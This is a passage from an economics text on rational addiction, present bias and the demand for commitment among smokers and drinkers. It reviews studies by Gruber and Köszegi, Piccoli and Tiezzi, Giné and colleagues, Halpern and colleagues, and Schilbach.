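Part of the trouble is that infinitely many consumption paths satisfy the equation, which describes how consumption in three neighbouring years must be related if a person is following a plan. With Becker, Grossman and Murphy's coefficients, these paths combine a component that shrinks to 0.44 of its size each year and a component that grows about sevenfold each year. These growth factors, called roots, multiply to 1/δ, so one of them must be above 1 whenever a person discounts the future. A rational addict picks the one path without the growing component, because no reasonable plan has smoking increase sevenfold every year.

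But the equation still allows for the explosive paths, and the usual statistical methods assume that a series does not explode, as Laporte, Dass and Ferguson pointed out in 2017. According to Dragone and Raggi, Laporte and her colleagues found that the estimates could be unreliable even in simulated data that followed the theory, and that researchers cannot dependably recover the discount factor from them.

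Dragone and Raggi propose estimating the planner's chosen path directly. Discarding the explosive paths makes it possible to replace next year's consumption with the prices that determine it. In the simple case with d at 1, and leaving out the constant, this gives

cₜ = λcₜ₋₁ − (φλ/θ)(pₜ + δλpₜ₊₁ + (δλ)²pₜ₊₂ + …)

where λ is the smaller root. The equation contains only one past value of consumption and no future values. Addiction requires λ to lie between 0 and 1, and foresight requires future prices to matter. With Becker, Grossman and Murphy's coefficients δλ is 0.14, so next year's price should count for only about a seventh as much as this year's. That is a faint signal, and trends in state taxes could easily swamp it.

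To test the method, Dragone and Raggi simulated consumers whose purchases were persistent but who never looked ahead, and others who were rational addicts. With the one-lag equation they could distinguish the two groups. Their estimates of the price elasticity were also accurate, even when the simulated prices partly responded to demand. When they applied the method to the Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges no longer looked addictive, while cigarettes still did.

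This goes a long way towards resolving the milk paradox, but it is weaker evidence that smokers plan. The simulated series in the first experiment ran for 500 periods, far longer than any yearly record of cigarette sales. Dragone and Raggi also count either a negative or a positive effect of future price as evidence of foresight, because consumers may stock up before a price rise. By that standard, the significant +0.282 effect in Gruber and Köszegi's results might count as foresight, although people are unlikely to store cigarettes for a year. The one-lag equation also doesn't address the objection that smokers seldom know next year's price.

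### Taxes that smokers know are coming

Gruber and Köszegi avoided that objection by looking only at price rises that smokers could have known about. They searched state legislative records for the date on which each cigarette tax increase passed and the date on which it took effect. In 68 cases between 1973 and 1996 there was at least one full month between the two, and the longest gap was seven months. They then estimated, month by month and state by state,

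smoking = a + b × (tax in force) + g × (tax enacted) + state and month effects

The two tax rates are the same except between the vote and the starting date. So g measures how smoking changes when people can know the tax will rise but it hasn't yet. The analysis excludes the months in which a tax passed or took effect, because either event could fall at any point in the month.

Cigarette sales rose between the announcement of a tax increase and the date it took effect (g was 2.307, with a standard error of 1.066), because buyers hoarded cigarettes before the tax went up. In November 1988, for example, California announced that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6. Shops may have done some of this hoarding, but in 10 of the 12 largest recent tax changes the new tax also applied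 to cigarettes already on the shelves, which removed the shops' reason to hoard.

Hoarding before a tax increase shows that consumers notice future prices, but people would also stock up on goods that aren't addictive, such as batteries. The theory of rational addiction predicts that smoking itself falls before the tax takes effect, so a test needs data on how much people smoke, not just how much they buy. This problem doesn't arise for habits that can't be stored. Economists running a field experiment on handwashing in India, for instance, could announce incentives in advance without hoarding distorting the results. For cigarettes, Gruber and Köszegi used birth certificates, which from 1989 recorded in most states whether the mother smoked and how much. These covered about 4 million births a year, with a typical sample of more than 5,000 women for each state and month. About 16 per cent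 of the women smoked.

Smoking among these women fell during the gap. The coefficient g was −0.344 (standard error 0.142), measured in cigarettes a day per woman for each dollar of tax in 1982 money. An announced rise of 25 cents would therefore cut average smoking by 0.086 cigarettes a day, or 4.5 per cent of the average of 1.92, which includes the women who didn't smoke. Given the sampling error, the true effect could plausibly be as small as a fifth of the estimate or nearly twice as large.

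Once a tax had been in force for a couple of months, its total effect was −0.677, including the effect of the announcement and the immediate and delayed effects of the tax itself. About half of the fall in smoking came before the tax took effect. Women may have been reacting to the future price, or to something else that happened at the same time.

Gruber and Köszegi tested several other explanations for their result. Quarterly price data for one brand showed little sign that shops had raised prices early. In Alaska, for example, which passed a 70-cent tax in May 1997 to start in October, the price rose by only 4 cents in the third quarter and then by 88 cents in the fourth. Allowing for slow trends in each state changed the coefficient only to −0.271, and comparing smoking before and after each announcement gave −0.299. Both estimates are more than twice their standard errors, whereas the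 older result had failed similar checks. Accounting for new laws against smoking in public places made little difference to the results.

Publicity is harder to rule out. A debate about a cigarette tax might make women more worried about smoking, or less willing to admit to it. Gruber and Köszegi searched Boston newspapers before two Massachusetts tax rises and found no increase in anti-smoking advertising. They also tested whether an announcement had an effect independent of the size of the tax, and found none. As they admit, this test isn't conclusive, because a bigger tax probably provokes more debate.

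The study is still better evidence of foresight than the annual estimates, because it uses price rises that people could know about in advance and measures smoking instead of sales. But the women in it who smoked were lighter smokers than most, averaging about 12 cigarettes a day against 18.7 for adult smokers in general, and many had probably been trying to cut down during pregnancy. Women already thinking about quitting may respond to a coming price rise that long-term heavy smokers would ignore. The result also doesn't show that smokers keep to their plans, since a smoker with a present bias could also cut back before a tax she knew was coming.

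## Present bias, and why looking ahead does not rule it out

Becker and Murphy assumed that smokers look ahead and are time consistent. Gruber and Köszegi still assumed foresight but not time consistency, and asked whether smokers' responses to prices could show which model was right.

Their reasons for dropping time consistency were mostly indirect. They conceded that little evidence from outside the laboratory contradicted it. But experiments had repeatedly found that people discount more steeply over near delays than over distant ones, and they knew of no evidence that favoured consistent preferences over inconsistent ones.

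### Putting β into the Becker–Murphy model

In Gruber and Köszegi's version, a smoker's satisfaction in each period is v(c, S) + u(y), with c, S and y as in Becker and Murphy's model. She spends her whole income each period. Her stock changes according to

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)(Sₜ + cₜ)

so a cigarette starts to wear off in the period in which she smokes it. If d is 0.6, then 100 cigarettes smoked this month add 40 to next month's stock. The one substantial change to Becker and Murphy's model is the addition of β.

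Experiments give a rough idea of how large β might be. People discount small rewards by 10 to 30 per cent a week, which implies a β of at least 0.7 if they treat the coming week as the present. Other work found discounting of 20 to 30 per cent over a month. The economist David Laibson, who popularised present-biased discounting, used a β of 0.6.

Let Nₜ be the net benefit of one more cigarette in period t, meaning the enjoyment it gives at once minus the value of what the money would otherwise have bought. Let hₜ₊₁ be the harm that an extra unit of stock does in the next period. A time-consistent smoker's best plan satisfies

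Nₜ = δ(1 − d)(Nₜ₊₁ + hₜ₊₁)

To see why, suppose she smokes one extra cigarette this period, then cuts back next period by just enough to return her stock to its planned path. Next period 1 − d of the extra cigarette is still in her stock, so she has to smoke 1 − d fewer, and she loses Nₜ₊₁ for each one she gives up. She also bears the harm from the larger stock in the meantime. If her plan is the best one, this swap leaves her equally well off.

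A present-biased smoker can't count on making that swap, because next period she will have different priorities. Gruber and Köszegi treat a sophisticated smoker as a series of selves, one for each period, who play a game against each other. Each self chooses her own smoking, knowing how the later ones will react to the stock she leaves them. The condition becomes

Nₜ = δ(1 − d)[(1 + (1 − β)r)Nₜ₊₁ + βhₜ₊₁]

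where r is the number of extra cigarettes that the next self smokes for each extra unit of stock. When β is 1, this is the time-consistent condition again.

The β in front of hₜ₊₁ makes her smoke more, because she gives next period's harm less than its full weight. The term (1 − β)r makes her smoke less. A larger stock will lead her next self to smoke more, and the two selves disagree about whether those extra cigarettes are worth it. The next self smokes up to the point where the benefit to her, Nₜ₊₁, equals the later harm after she has reduced it by β. Today's self reduces that benefit to βNₜ₊₁, because it is also in her future, but the later harm still counts for Nₜ₊₁. Each extra cigarette her next self smokes is therefore a loss of (1 − β)Nₜ₊₁ to today's self. For example, if β is 0.7, r is 0.66 and Nₜ₊₁ is worth $1, an extra unit of stock means a loss of about 20 cents. She smokes a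 little less today to avoid some of this loss.

A naive smoker has no such reason for restraint, because she expects her next self to follow today's plan. The same assumptions imply that her choice satisfies

Nₜ = βδ(1 − d)(N*ₜ₊₁ + hₜ₊₁)

where N*ₜ₊₁ is the net benefit of another cigarette next period if she smokes as much as she now plans to. This is the time-consistent condition with all the future costs reduced by β, and it depends on a plan that she will not carry out.

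Present bias also makes a good addictive for more people. Using the coefficients α_cS for reinforcement and α_SS for growing harm, as in Becker and Murphy's model, consumption rises with the stock when

α_cS > −α_SS × βδ(1 − d)²/(1 − δ(1 − d)²)

If δ is 1, d is 0.60 and α_SS is −0.6, reinforcement has to exceed 0.114 for a time-consistent person and 0.080 for a sophisticated person with a β of 0.7.

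### Quitting tomorrow

The difference between the naive and the sophisticated smoker is easier to see when smoking is a yes-or-no choice. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used such a model in the 1990s. In each period a person chooses whether to take a hit, and she is hooked if she took one in the previous period.

Suppose an evening without cigarettes is worth 10 to a person who isn't hooked. For a hooked smoker, an evening with cigarettes is worth 7 and her first evening without them is worth −5, after which she is free of the habit. Suppose also that δ is 1 and that she has a month of evenings ahead of her. Quitting today instead of tomorrow changes only the first two evenings. Quitting today gives her −5 and then 10, a total of 5, while quitting tomorrow gives her 7 and then −5, a total of 2. A time-consistent smoker therefore quits today.

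If β is 0.7, quitting today is worth −5 + 0.7 × 10 = 2, and quitting tomorrow is worth 7 + 0.7 × (−5) = 3.5. A naive smoker therefore smokes tonight and intends to quit tomorrow. Tomorrow she faces the same comparison and puts it off again. She keeps delaying until too few evenings remain for quitting to be worthwhile. Yet on each of the earlier evenings, she would rather quit at once than smoke for the rest of the month.

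The sophisticated smoker predicts what she will do tomorrow. She would accept a delay of one day, for the reason just given, but not two. Over the first three evenings, quitting today is worth −5 + 0.7 × (10 + 10) = 9, and quitting in two days is worth 7 + 0.7 × (7 − 5) = 8.4. So she smokes tonight if she expects to quit tomorrow, and quits tonight if she expects to put it off tomorrow. Working backwards from the end of the month, she finds that she will quit either today or tomorrow. In this example, knowing her own weakness is enough to make her quit, although she may smoke one evening longer than she would have chosen in advance.

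Gruber and Köszegi cite some evidence that young smokers are naive. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the seniors who expected to stop were about as likely to be smoking five years later (74 per cent) as those who expected to continue (72 per cent). Young smokers therefore predict their own behaviour badly, but present bias need not be the cause, since a teenager who underestimates how strong her cravings will become would make the same mistake.

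### Why both kinds of smoker cut down early

As in Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker who expects to cut down when the price goes up has less reason to add to her stock now. Gruber and Köszegi call this the "make quitting easier" effect. It does not require time consistency, because naive and sophisticated smokers both expect to smoke less at the higher price.

A known price rise also gives people a reason to smoke more while cigarettes are cheap, which works against the first effect. For a time-consistent person, the first effect is larger whenever the good is addictive. For a sophisticated person, it is larger only if reinforcement is somewhat stronger than that. With the numbers above, she cuts back early only if α_cS exceeds about 0.12, although the good is already addictive for her above 0.08. Few people would put cigarettes near that boundary.

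To compare the responses, suppose that δ is 1, α_cc is −1, α_cS is 0.7 and α_SS is −0.6, where α_cc measures how quickly extra smoking becomes less rewarding. The formulas use three quantities, r, m and k. The next self's response r solves

r = −1 + (α_cS − α_cc)/m

where

m = −α_cc + δ(1 − d)²[(1 + (1 − β)r)(α_cc r + α_cS) − β(α_cS r + α_SS)]

The third is

k = δ(1 − d)[βα_cS − (1 + (1 − β)r)α_cc]/m

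which measures how far a cut that she expects to make next period, at any given stock, reduces her smoking now. For the sophisticated smoker, the response to a permanent price rise that starts next period, as a share of the response to one that starts now, is

1 − (1 − k)/(1 − x), where x = δ(1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)r)

For the time-consistent smoker, the share simplifies to δ(1 − d)r/(1 − δ(1 − d)). When d is 0.60, her r is 0.647, so the share is 0.4 × 0.647/0.6, or 43 per cent. For the sophisticated smoker with β at 0.7, k is 0.661 and x is 0.480, so the share is 35 per cent.

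The table shows how much price rises starting at different dates cut smoking in this period. Each figure is a multiple of the cut that the same price rise would cause if smoking had no lasting effects.

| | Consistent, d = 0.60 | Sophisticated, β = 0.7, d = 0.60 | Naive, β = 0.7, d = 0.60 | Consistent, d = 0.657 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise starts now | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Starts next period | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
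| Next-period response as a share of the immediate one | 43% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Starts in two periods | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

If d is known, present bias is visible in the share, which falls from 43 to 35 per cent. But a time-consistent smoker whose stock wears off slightly faster, at 0.657 a period, also has a share of 35 per cent, and her responses are almost the same size. No one knows the depreciation rate of a smoking habit to within six percentage points, and many studies assume it is 1. The naive and sophisticated columns are nearly identical, which supports Gruber and Köszegi's decision to analyse only the sophisticated smoker in detail.

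In the yes-or-no model with prices added, by contrast, neither kind of smoker quits before a price rise that she knows is coming. Quitting is a single step, and taking it early does not make it easier, so she may as well smoke until the price goes up. Smokers therefore respond early to a price rise only if they can cut down gradually.

When β is low, the sophisticated smoker might also respond to a permanent price rise by smoking much more right away, because the higher price will restrain her later selves and she has less need to restrain herself now. Gruber and Köszegi found this implausible for cigarettes and made assumptions that exclude it. They thought a milder version was realistic, and gave the example of normally restrained people who get very drunk before starting a demanding job because they know the job will stop them from making it a habit.

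### The test that the data could not support

The last row of the table suggests a way to tell the models apart. The two smokers react alike to a price rise next period, but when the rise is two periods away, the present-biased smoker reacts by 0.35 and the consistent one by 0.30. Gruber and Köszegi proposed using responses to price changes at several dates to distinguish the models, and said that in principle these responses could also give estimates of β and δ.

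They could not run this test. Even when they combined all the months between the passing of a tax and its start, their estimate of the early response was only 2.3 times its standard error. The standard error was therefore more than 40 per cent of the estimate, while the two smokers' responses in the example differ by about 13 per cent. The test would also need to split this period into shorter windows, but most announced taxes in the years covered by the birth records had only one or two full months between the vote and the start. The estimates for separate windows were too imprecise to compare.

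Data on more births would not have been enough, because the example also holds the smokers' tastes fixed. Suppose instead that the consistent smoker has weaker reinforcement, with α_cS at 0.56, and a stock that wears off at 0.52 a period. Her responses to price rises starting now or at any later date are then in the same proportions as those of the smoker with β at 0.7. The two patterns differ only once the higher price is in force. After one period, the present-biased smoker's initial cut has grown by 27 per cent and the consistent smoker's by 18 per cent. The test therefore has to include the response to past price changes as well as future ones.

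Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, traced the history of the test and tried to adapt it. The test was first proposed in the working-paper version of the tax study, and the published article only refers readers back to that version. In the adaptation, if smokers are time-consistent, the ratio of the future price effect to the current one should equal the ratio of the current effect to the past one. But by the paper's own formulas, the two ratios differ for every discount factor and depreciation rate, and neither contains β. Comparing them therefore does not test for present bias.

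### Looking for β in a demand equation

A different test, and a better one, is the basis of the published article. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, start from the usual equation, which relates this year's smoking to smoking and prices in the years on either side, and add β to the smoker's discounting. When the stock does not wear off fully within a year, the equation is

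cₜ = constant + θ_L cₜ₋₁ + δθ_F cₜ₊₁ + terms in last year's, this year's and next year's prices

with

θ_L proportional to α_cS − α_cc(1 − d)

θ_F proportional to βα_cS − α_cc(1 − d)

If β is 1, then θ_L and θ_F are equal. Dividing the effect of next year's price by the effect of last year's price gives δ, which can then be removed from the coefficient on future smoking to compare what is left with the coefficient on past smoking. Most earlier studies assumed full depreciation, which makes past and future prices drop out of the equation, so δ and β cannot be separated.

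The ratio θ_F/θ_L is an upper limit on β, because the second term in each expression does not depend on β. With the values used above (α_cS = 0.7, α_cc = −1 and d = 0.60), a β of 0.7 gives a ratio of 0.81.

Piccoli and Tiezzi applied the test to a Russian household survey for 2006 to 2018, which recorded how many cigarettes each person smoked a day and the prices in local shops. Their preferred estimate uses 17,387 observations on 4,675 smokers aged 22 to 74. The coefficient on past smoking is 0.407 and on future smoking 0.399. The price coefficients are 0.0309 for last year and 0.0306 for next year. They imply a δ of 0.988 and an upper limit on β of 0.991. The test did not reject time consistency (p = 0.991).

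This is weak evidence that Russian smokers are consistent, because the estimates are too imprecise to show present bias if it exists. The estimated ratio is 0.009 below 1, and a p-value of 0.991 means that this gap is about 0.011 standard errors, so one standard error is roughly 0.8. With an error that large, the test would not have rejected consistency even if the estimated ratio had been 0.5. The ratio is imprecise because the test divides one price effect by another, and each is only about twice its standard error. The price effects are also sensitive to the estimation method. In the article's other five sets of estimates, the coefficient on next year's price is close to zero, and in three of them it is negative, which would make the discount factor negative or meaningless.

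The test also cannot detect sophisticated smokers. It works for naive and time-consistent people because both solve an ordinary planning problem, a result Piccoli and Tiezzi take from O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (2002). A sophisticated smoker's behaviour results from the game between her selves and follows a different equation. Piccoli and Tiezzi argue that naive people may be more common in practice than sophisticated ones.

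The derivation has a further problem, even for naive smokers, because it combines a smoker's conditions for successive years as though she expected the same future in each. A time-consistent smoker does, apart from surprises, but a naive one revises her plan every year because she keeps smoking more than she meant to. The cₜ₊₁ in her decision is what she plans to smoke next year, whereas the survey records what she does smoke. If she is present biased, the two differ systematically, and the test is supposed to detect that difference.

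### Young smokers and adult smokers

Many people suspect that present bias is strongest among the young, and supporters of the American laws that raised the age for buying tobacco to 21 used this as an argument. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, applied their test separately to smokers aged 21 or under and to smokers aged 30 to 65, using more years of the same Russian survey, from 1994 to 2020. They treated the gap between planned and actual smoking as measurement error and chose their instruments to deal with it.

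| | Aged 21 or under | Aged 30 to 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 2,037 | 31,189 |
| Coefficient on past smoking | 0.339 | 0.442 |
| Coefficient on future smoking | 0.183 | 0.427 |
| Upper limit on β | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Discount factor δ | 0.543 | 0.969 |

They found no present bias in either group, but the young discounted the future far more heavily. A δ of 0.543 means that a young smoker values next year's satisfaction at little more than half of this year's. When they assumed full depreciation and re-estimated δ from smoking alone, it was 0.538 for the young and 0.988 for the adults. Chaloupka had also found that young Americans behaved more myopically than older ones. But the sample is small, and the standard error on the young smokers' future coefficient is 0.071, so their true discount factor could be much higher. The p-values for β are as close to 1 as before and imply similarly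 large errors, so the failure to find present bias is again weak evidence against it.

Piccoli and Tiezzi describe the difference between the age groups as a form of time inconsistency over the life cycle. Whether it is depends on how a 20-year-old weighs the years of her thirties against each other. If she now counts age 32 at about half of age 31, but will count the two almost equally when she is 31, she will abandon her present plans. If she already counts them almost equally, her discount factor depends on her age without making her inconsistent. Estimates of how each group trades off adjacent years cannot distinguish these two cases.

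They also suggest that yearly data may hide present bias, because present bias concerns the pull of a cigarette in the next few minutes or days. For contrast, they cite a 2021 study by Blow, Browning and Crawford, which used quarterly data on general spending by Spanish households and did not allow for addiction. Only 2 per cent of households behaved in line with exponential discounting, while 45 per cent behaved in line with present bias, and the average β was 0.836. The shorter period may well explain part of the difference. But that study also used a different method and different goods, and a model with an extra parameter always fits at least as many households as the same model without it.

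### What it takes to identify β

Economists who want to estimate β often model the smoker's full decision and choose the parameters that best reproduce what people do. Piccoli and Tiezzi mention two such structural studies. Levy (2010) estimated the degree of present bias among smokers, and Chaloupka and colleagues (2019) modelled quitting with present bias, naivety about it, and mistaken beliefs about future tastes. Full models still need the right kind of variation in the data, which a simple case illustrates.

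Suppose smoking tonight causes a person a fixed amount of extra discomfort, which she feels tonight, tomorrow or the day after, depending on the case. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.9 a day, she gives the discomfort a weight of 1 if it comes tonight, 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if it comes tomorrow and 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.567 if it comes the day after. An economist who sees how strongly she reacts in each case can divide the third weight by the second to get δ, and the second by δ to get β. If he sees only the first two cases, he can't distinguish her from a time-consistent person with a δ of 0.63. So he needs to see how she reacts to discomfort at three dates, including one when she feels it immediately.

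The delayed cost must also leave tonight's pleasure unchanged, or a researcher would mistake a difference in taste for a difference in patience. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. A price rise that smokers know about in advance satisfies it reasonably well, because next month's price does not change how a cigarette tastes tonight. Expected harm to health is less likely to satisfy it. A woman whose father died of lung cancer may expect more harm from smoking, but she may also enjoy it less. Beliefs are a further problem, because if she doesn't think the harm applies to her, her weak response will look like a low β.

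Even a good instrument such as an announced price measures β only indirectly. Next month's price matters tonight because of what the smoker expects to smoke next month, so the estimate of β depends on whether the economist assumes that she predicts her own behaviour correctly. A naive smoker and a sophisticated one with the same β can have different expectations about next month and still react almost identically to its price, as the table of price responses showed. Cash penalties that depend only on tonight's choice avoid this problem but have another. If she can borrow or save, she can cover a dollar owed tomorrow by spending less on any day, so her response to the penalty will show little about how she weighs tonight's pleasure against tomorrow's.

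The meaning of β also depends on the length of the model's periods. The present is a whole year in a model with yearly periods and only today in one with daily periods, so a β of 0.9 means something different in each. Gruber and Köszegi admitted that their two-parameter rule is a theoretical device and gives no guidance on how long the present lasts. These difficulties are one reason economists also look for smokers who restrict their own later choices.

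## Demand for commitment among smokers and heavy drinkers

A smoker who pays to make her later smoking harder gives more direct evidence of a self-control problem than her response to prices can. Gruber and Köszegi suggested that she could do this by handing over money that she loses if she keeps smoking. Economists have since offered contracts of this kind to smokers in the Philippines and the United States, and something similar to heavy drinkers in India.

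### Why anyone would pay to lose an option

Suppose an evening's drinking gives a woman pleasure worth 10 and causes her harm worth 12 the next day, and that δ is 1. If she is time consistent, she doesn't drink, with or without a fine for drinking. On a few special evenings the pleasure is 20, so she drinks, as she would have wanted in advance. A fine on those evenings would either cost her money or stop her doing something worthwhile, so she would never pay to be subject to one.

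If β is 0.7, the harm counts for only 8.4 when the evening comes, so she drinks on ordinary evenings too, against her own plan. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this. An immediate fine of 2 would stop her from drinking on an ordinary evening and spare her a net loss of 2, so she would pay something to have it in place. A naive woman with the same β expects to abstain on ordinary evenings anyway, so she sees the fine only as a cost on special ones. Laibson (2018) said in a lecture that naive people prefer freedom, all else being equal.

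Nicotine patches make a day without cigarettes less unpleasant, so a time-consistent smoker who wants to quit has good reason to buy them. Buying them is therefore no sign of a self-control problem. One way to tell a commitment device from a quitting aid is to ask whether a smoker who was certain to keep to her plan would still want it. She would want the patch but not a fine for smoking. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, defines commitment as a restriction on a person's options that brings no outside benefit. Few real arrangements meet this definition. A rehabilitation clinic keeps an addict away from the drug, but it also treats his withdrawal, so checking in is weak evidence of a self-control problem by itself.

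### Deposits that smokers can lose

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested the deposit idea with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. In 2006 and 2007 the bank's staff approached 2,000 smokers and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. Those who signed up deposited at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and for six months could add money but not withdraw it. They then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. The bank returned the money to smokers who passed and gave it to charity if they failed or missed the test.

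Eighty-three people, or 11 per cent of those offered the contract, signed it. By the end of the six months the average signer had about 550 pesos at stake, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. A year after the start, when no money depended on the result, the bank tried to give everyone a surprise test. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had not. This is a large gain, because only about 9 to 15 per cent of the sample passed. Both figures are ranges because they depend on assumptions about the people the bank could not test, who were more than a third of the sample.

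The people who signed cannot explain the whole estimated effect, which is about 3.5 percentage points when untested people count as smokers. Only 21 of the 83 passed the test at 12 months, or 2.7 per cent of everyone who received the offer. Even if none of them would have quit without the account, the rest of the effect must come from chance or from people who turned the account down. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer itself may have made quitting seem more achievable. Chance is at least as likely, because the standard error is 1.8 points.

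It is also unclear what the signers wanted. Most smokers who received an offer could hand their deposits to a bank employee who visited every week. In the early waves of recruitment, when the bank assigned this service at random, about 22 per cent of smokers signed if the offer included it and 4 per cent if it did not. Smokers may have valued the visits as a convenience, as a way to save, or as pressure not to be caught smelling of smoke, and only the last of these counts as commitment. One man told an interviewer that he had joined because his wife had cancer and he wanted to save for her medicine.

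At six months, 54 of the 83 signers failed, losing about 280 pesos on average. Giné and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have been overconfident or only partly aware of their self-control problems, but add that a serious attempt can be worth making even if it fails. Several clients reported smoking less in the meantime, which may have been worth the lost money.

### Rewards against deposits

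*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared deposits with ordinary rewards in a larger trial. It enrolled 2,538 smokers who worked for the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark or were relatives or friends of its employees. One group received information and free quitting aids. Two groups could earn about $800 for staying off cigarettes for six months. In the other two, smokers had to put down $150 of their own money, and those who quit got it back along with about $650 more. Some programmes paid people individually and others in teams of six, with no detectable difference in quit rates.

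| | Accepted the offer | Abstinent for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | – | 6.0% |
| Rewards | 90.0% | 15.7% |
| Deposits | 13.7% | 10.2% |

The percentages in the last column include everyone assigned to a programme, whether or not they accepted it. Rewards did better because almost everyone accepted them. But people who accept a deposit contract are unusually keen to quit, so Halpern and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate the difference between the two kinds of programme for smokers who would have accepted either. For those smokers, deposits raised the abstinence rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did, with a plausible range of 3 to 23.

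The acceptance rate is weaker evidence of demand for commitment than it seems. With $650 on offer, a time-consistent smoker who thought she had a better than 19 per cent chance of quitting would gain on average by depositing $150, so she could sign up as a bet on herself. Refusals are equally hard to interpret, since a smoker who rated her chances at 10 per cent would be right to decline. The greater effectiveness of deposits does not require present bias either. Halpern and colleagues expected it because people generally try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

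### Drinkers who paid to be sober

Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, asked people to give up money for certain, which the deposit experiments had not done. He recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who reported drinking about 3 to 9 standard drinks a day. For three weeks in 2014, each man came to an office between 6 and 10 in the evening and took a breathalyser test. Some received 90 rupees a visit whatever the result. Others received 60 rupees, plus another 60 if the test showed no alcohol. The men earned about 300 rupees a day, so the payments were substantial.

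Another group tried the sobriety pay for three days and then chose, in two sessions about a week apart, how Schilbach would pay them for the next six visits. They could keep the sobriety pay or take a fixed sum. Each man made this choice for three different fixed sums, knowing that Schilbach would carry out one of the choices.

| Fixed sum on offer | Effect of choosing sobriety pay, if sober | If not sober | Chose sobriety pay in the first session |
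|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rupees | gains 30 | loses 30 | 60% |
| 120 rupees | no difference | loses 60 | 47% |
| 150 rupees | loses 30 | loses 90 | 31% |

Schilbach offered men a choice between a fixed payment and sobriety pay, which was worth at most 120 rupees a visit. Choosing sobriety pay over a fixed 90 rupees doesn't show a demand for commitment, because a man who expects to be sober on more than half his visits earns more that way. Against a fixed 120 rupees he can at best break even, and against 150 he is sure to lose money, yet nearly a third of the men chose sobriety pay over 150. Schilbach concluded that these men wanted to make their own drinking more expensive, which contradicts Becker and Murphy's model and fits Gruber and Köszegi's.

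Some of the men gave up a lot of money to get the sobriety pay. A man who expected to be sober on 8 visits out of 10 with the sobriety pay, and on 6 without it, would give up 420 rupees over ten visits compared with the 150-rupee alternative. That is 210 rupees for each extra sober visit, more than two-thirds of a day's earnings. Sobriety pay raised the share of men who arrived at the office sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third, but they mostly moved their drinking to later in the evening. Their total consumption fell by about 0.3 drinks a day, too little to distinguish from no change.

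Starting to drink later may still have helped the men. Those who could earn sobriety pay saved over 50 per cent more at the office than men who received similar amounts unconditionally, although their earnings hardly differed. An account that blocked withdrawals until the end of the study also raised savings, but not for men who already had sobriety pay. Schilbach takes this as a sign that alcohol itself makes people short-sighted. If so, a drinker's β is lower when he is drunk, which gives him a particular reason, when sober, to want to restrict what he can do when drunk.

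Several details suggest that the men understood what they were choosing. Staff explained the losses and checked that each man understood them, and demand for sobriety pay did not fall as the men gained experience of it. Sobriety also rose as much among the men who could choose as among those who had sobriety pay imposed on them, even though about a third of the first group opted out, so those who opted out were probably men it would not have helped. But Schilbach's sample was far from typical. Only 29 per cent of the men his staff approached reached the main part of the study, partly because he first required three consecutive days of attendance.

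### Why so few people commit

Sophisticated drinkers can limit their drinking without a formal contract by keeping little alcohol at home, which restricts them most when the shops are shut. Bernheim, Meer and Novarro (2016), in *Do Consumers Exploit Commitment Opportunities?*, used changes in American Sunday sales laws to test how common this strategy is. If many drinkers relied on it, longer Sunday shop hours would undermine it and drinking would rise. Bernheim and colleagues found that people drank more when states extended Sunday hours for bars, but not when they extended them for shops. Longer bar hours can raise drinking even if nobody wants commitment, because people can't stock up on an evening at a bar. The absence of an effect for shops suggests that few drinkers use the strategy, although it is easy to use. A small group could still use it without a visible effect on total sales.

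Demand for commitment is low in most experiments too. In one study surveyed by Schilbach, 59 per cent of American students restricted their future choices about tedious work when doing so was free, but only 9 per cent did when it cost 25 cents. One exception is a study in which 86 per cent of Kenyan dairy farmers accepted a price 15 per cent lower to be paid less often.

Naivety is one explanation for why so few present-biased people commit, but Laibson (2015) shows that even people who partly understand their bias may have good reason to decline. In his extension of a procrastination model, demand for commitment depends on how much the cost of a person's time varies from day to day, the cost of delay, the person's naivety, and the cost of the commitment itself. With realistic values, the perceived benefits of commitment are often smaller than its costs.

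An example from Laibson's lecture helps explain why the perceived benefits of commitment are small. Suppose an effort of size e reduces welfare by e²/2 now and raises it by e later. The best choice is e = 1, which gives a net gain of 0.5, whereas a present-biased person chooses e = β. If β is 0.7, her net gain is 0.455, so she loses 9 per cent of the possible gain. If she believes that her β is 0.9, she expects to lose only 1 per cent, and a small fee or some paperwork is enough to put her off committing. The loss is small because she departs only moderately from the best choice. A smoker who puts off quitting for years may lose far more, so this argument explains moderate overuse better than addiction.

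Variable circumstances also discourage commitment. With a fine of 2 for drinking, the woman in the earlier example gains 2 on each ordinary evening, but on special evenings she drinks and pays the fine. If a quarter of her evenings are special, the fine is still worth having, but a complete ban is not, because she would lose 8 on each special evening. Someone who turns down a strict commitment may therefore be fully aware of her present bias.

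### Why some people sign without needing to

Experiments can also overstate demand. A time-consistent person should always refuse a costly commitment, so any mistake she makes adds to the apparent demand. If a fifth of participants answered by tossing a coin, a tenth would sign up even if no one had a self-control problem.

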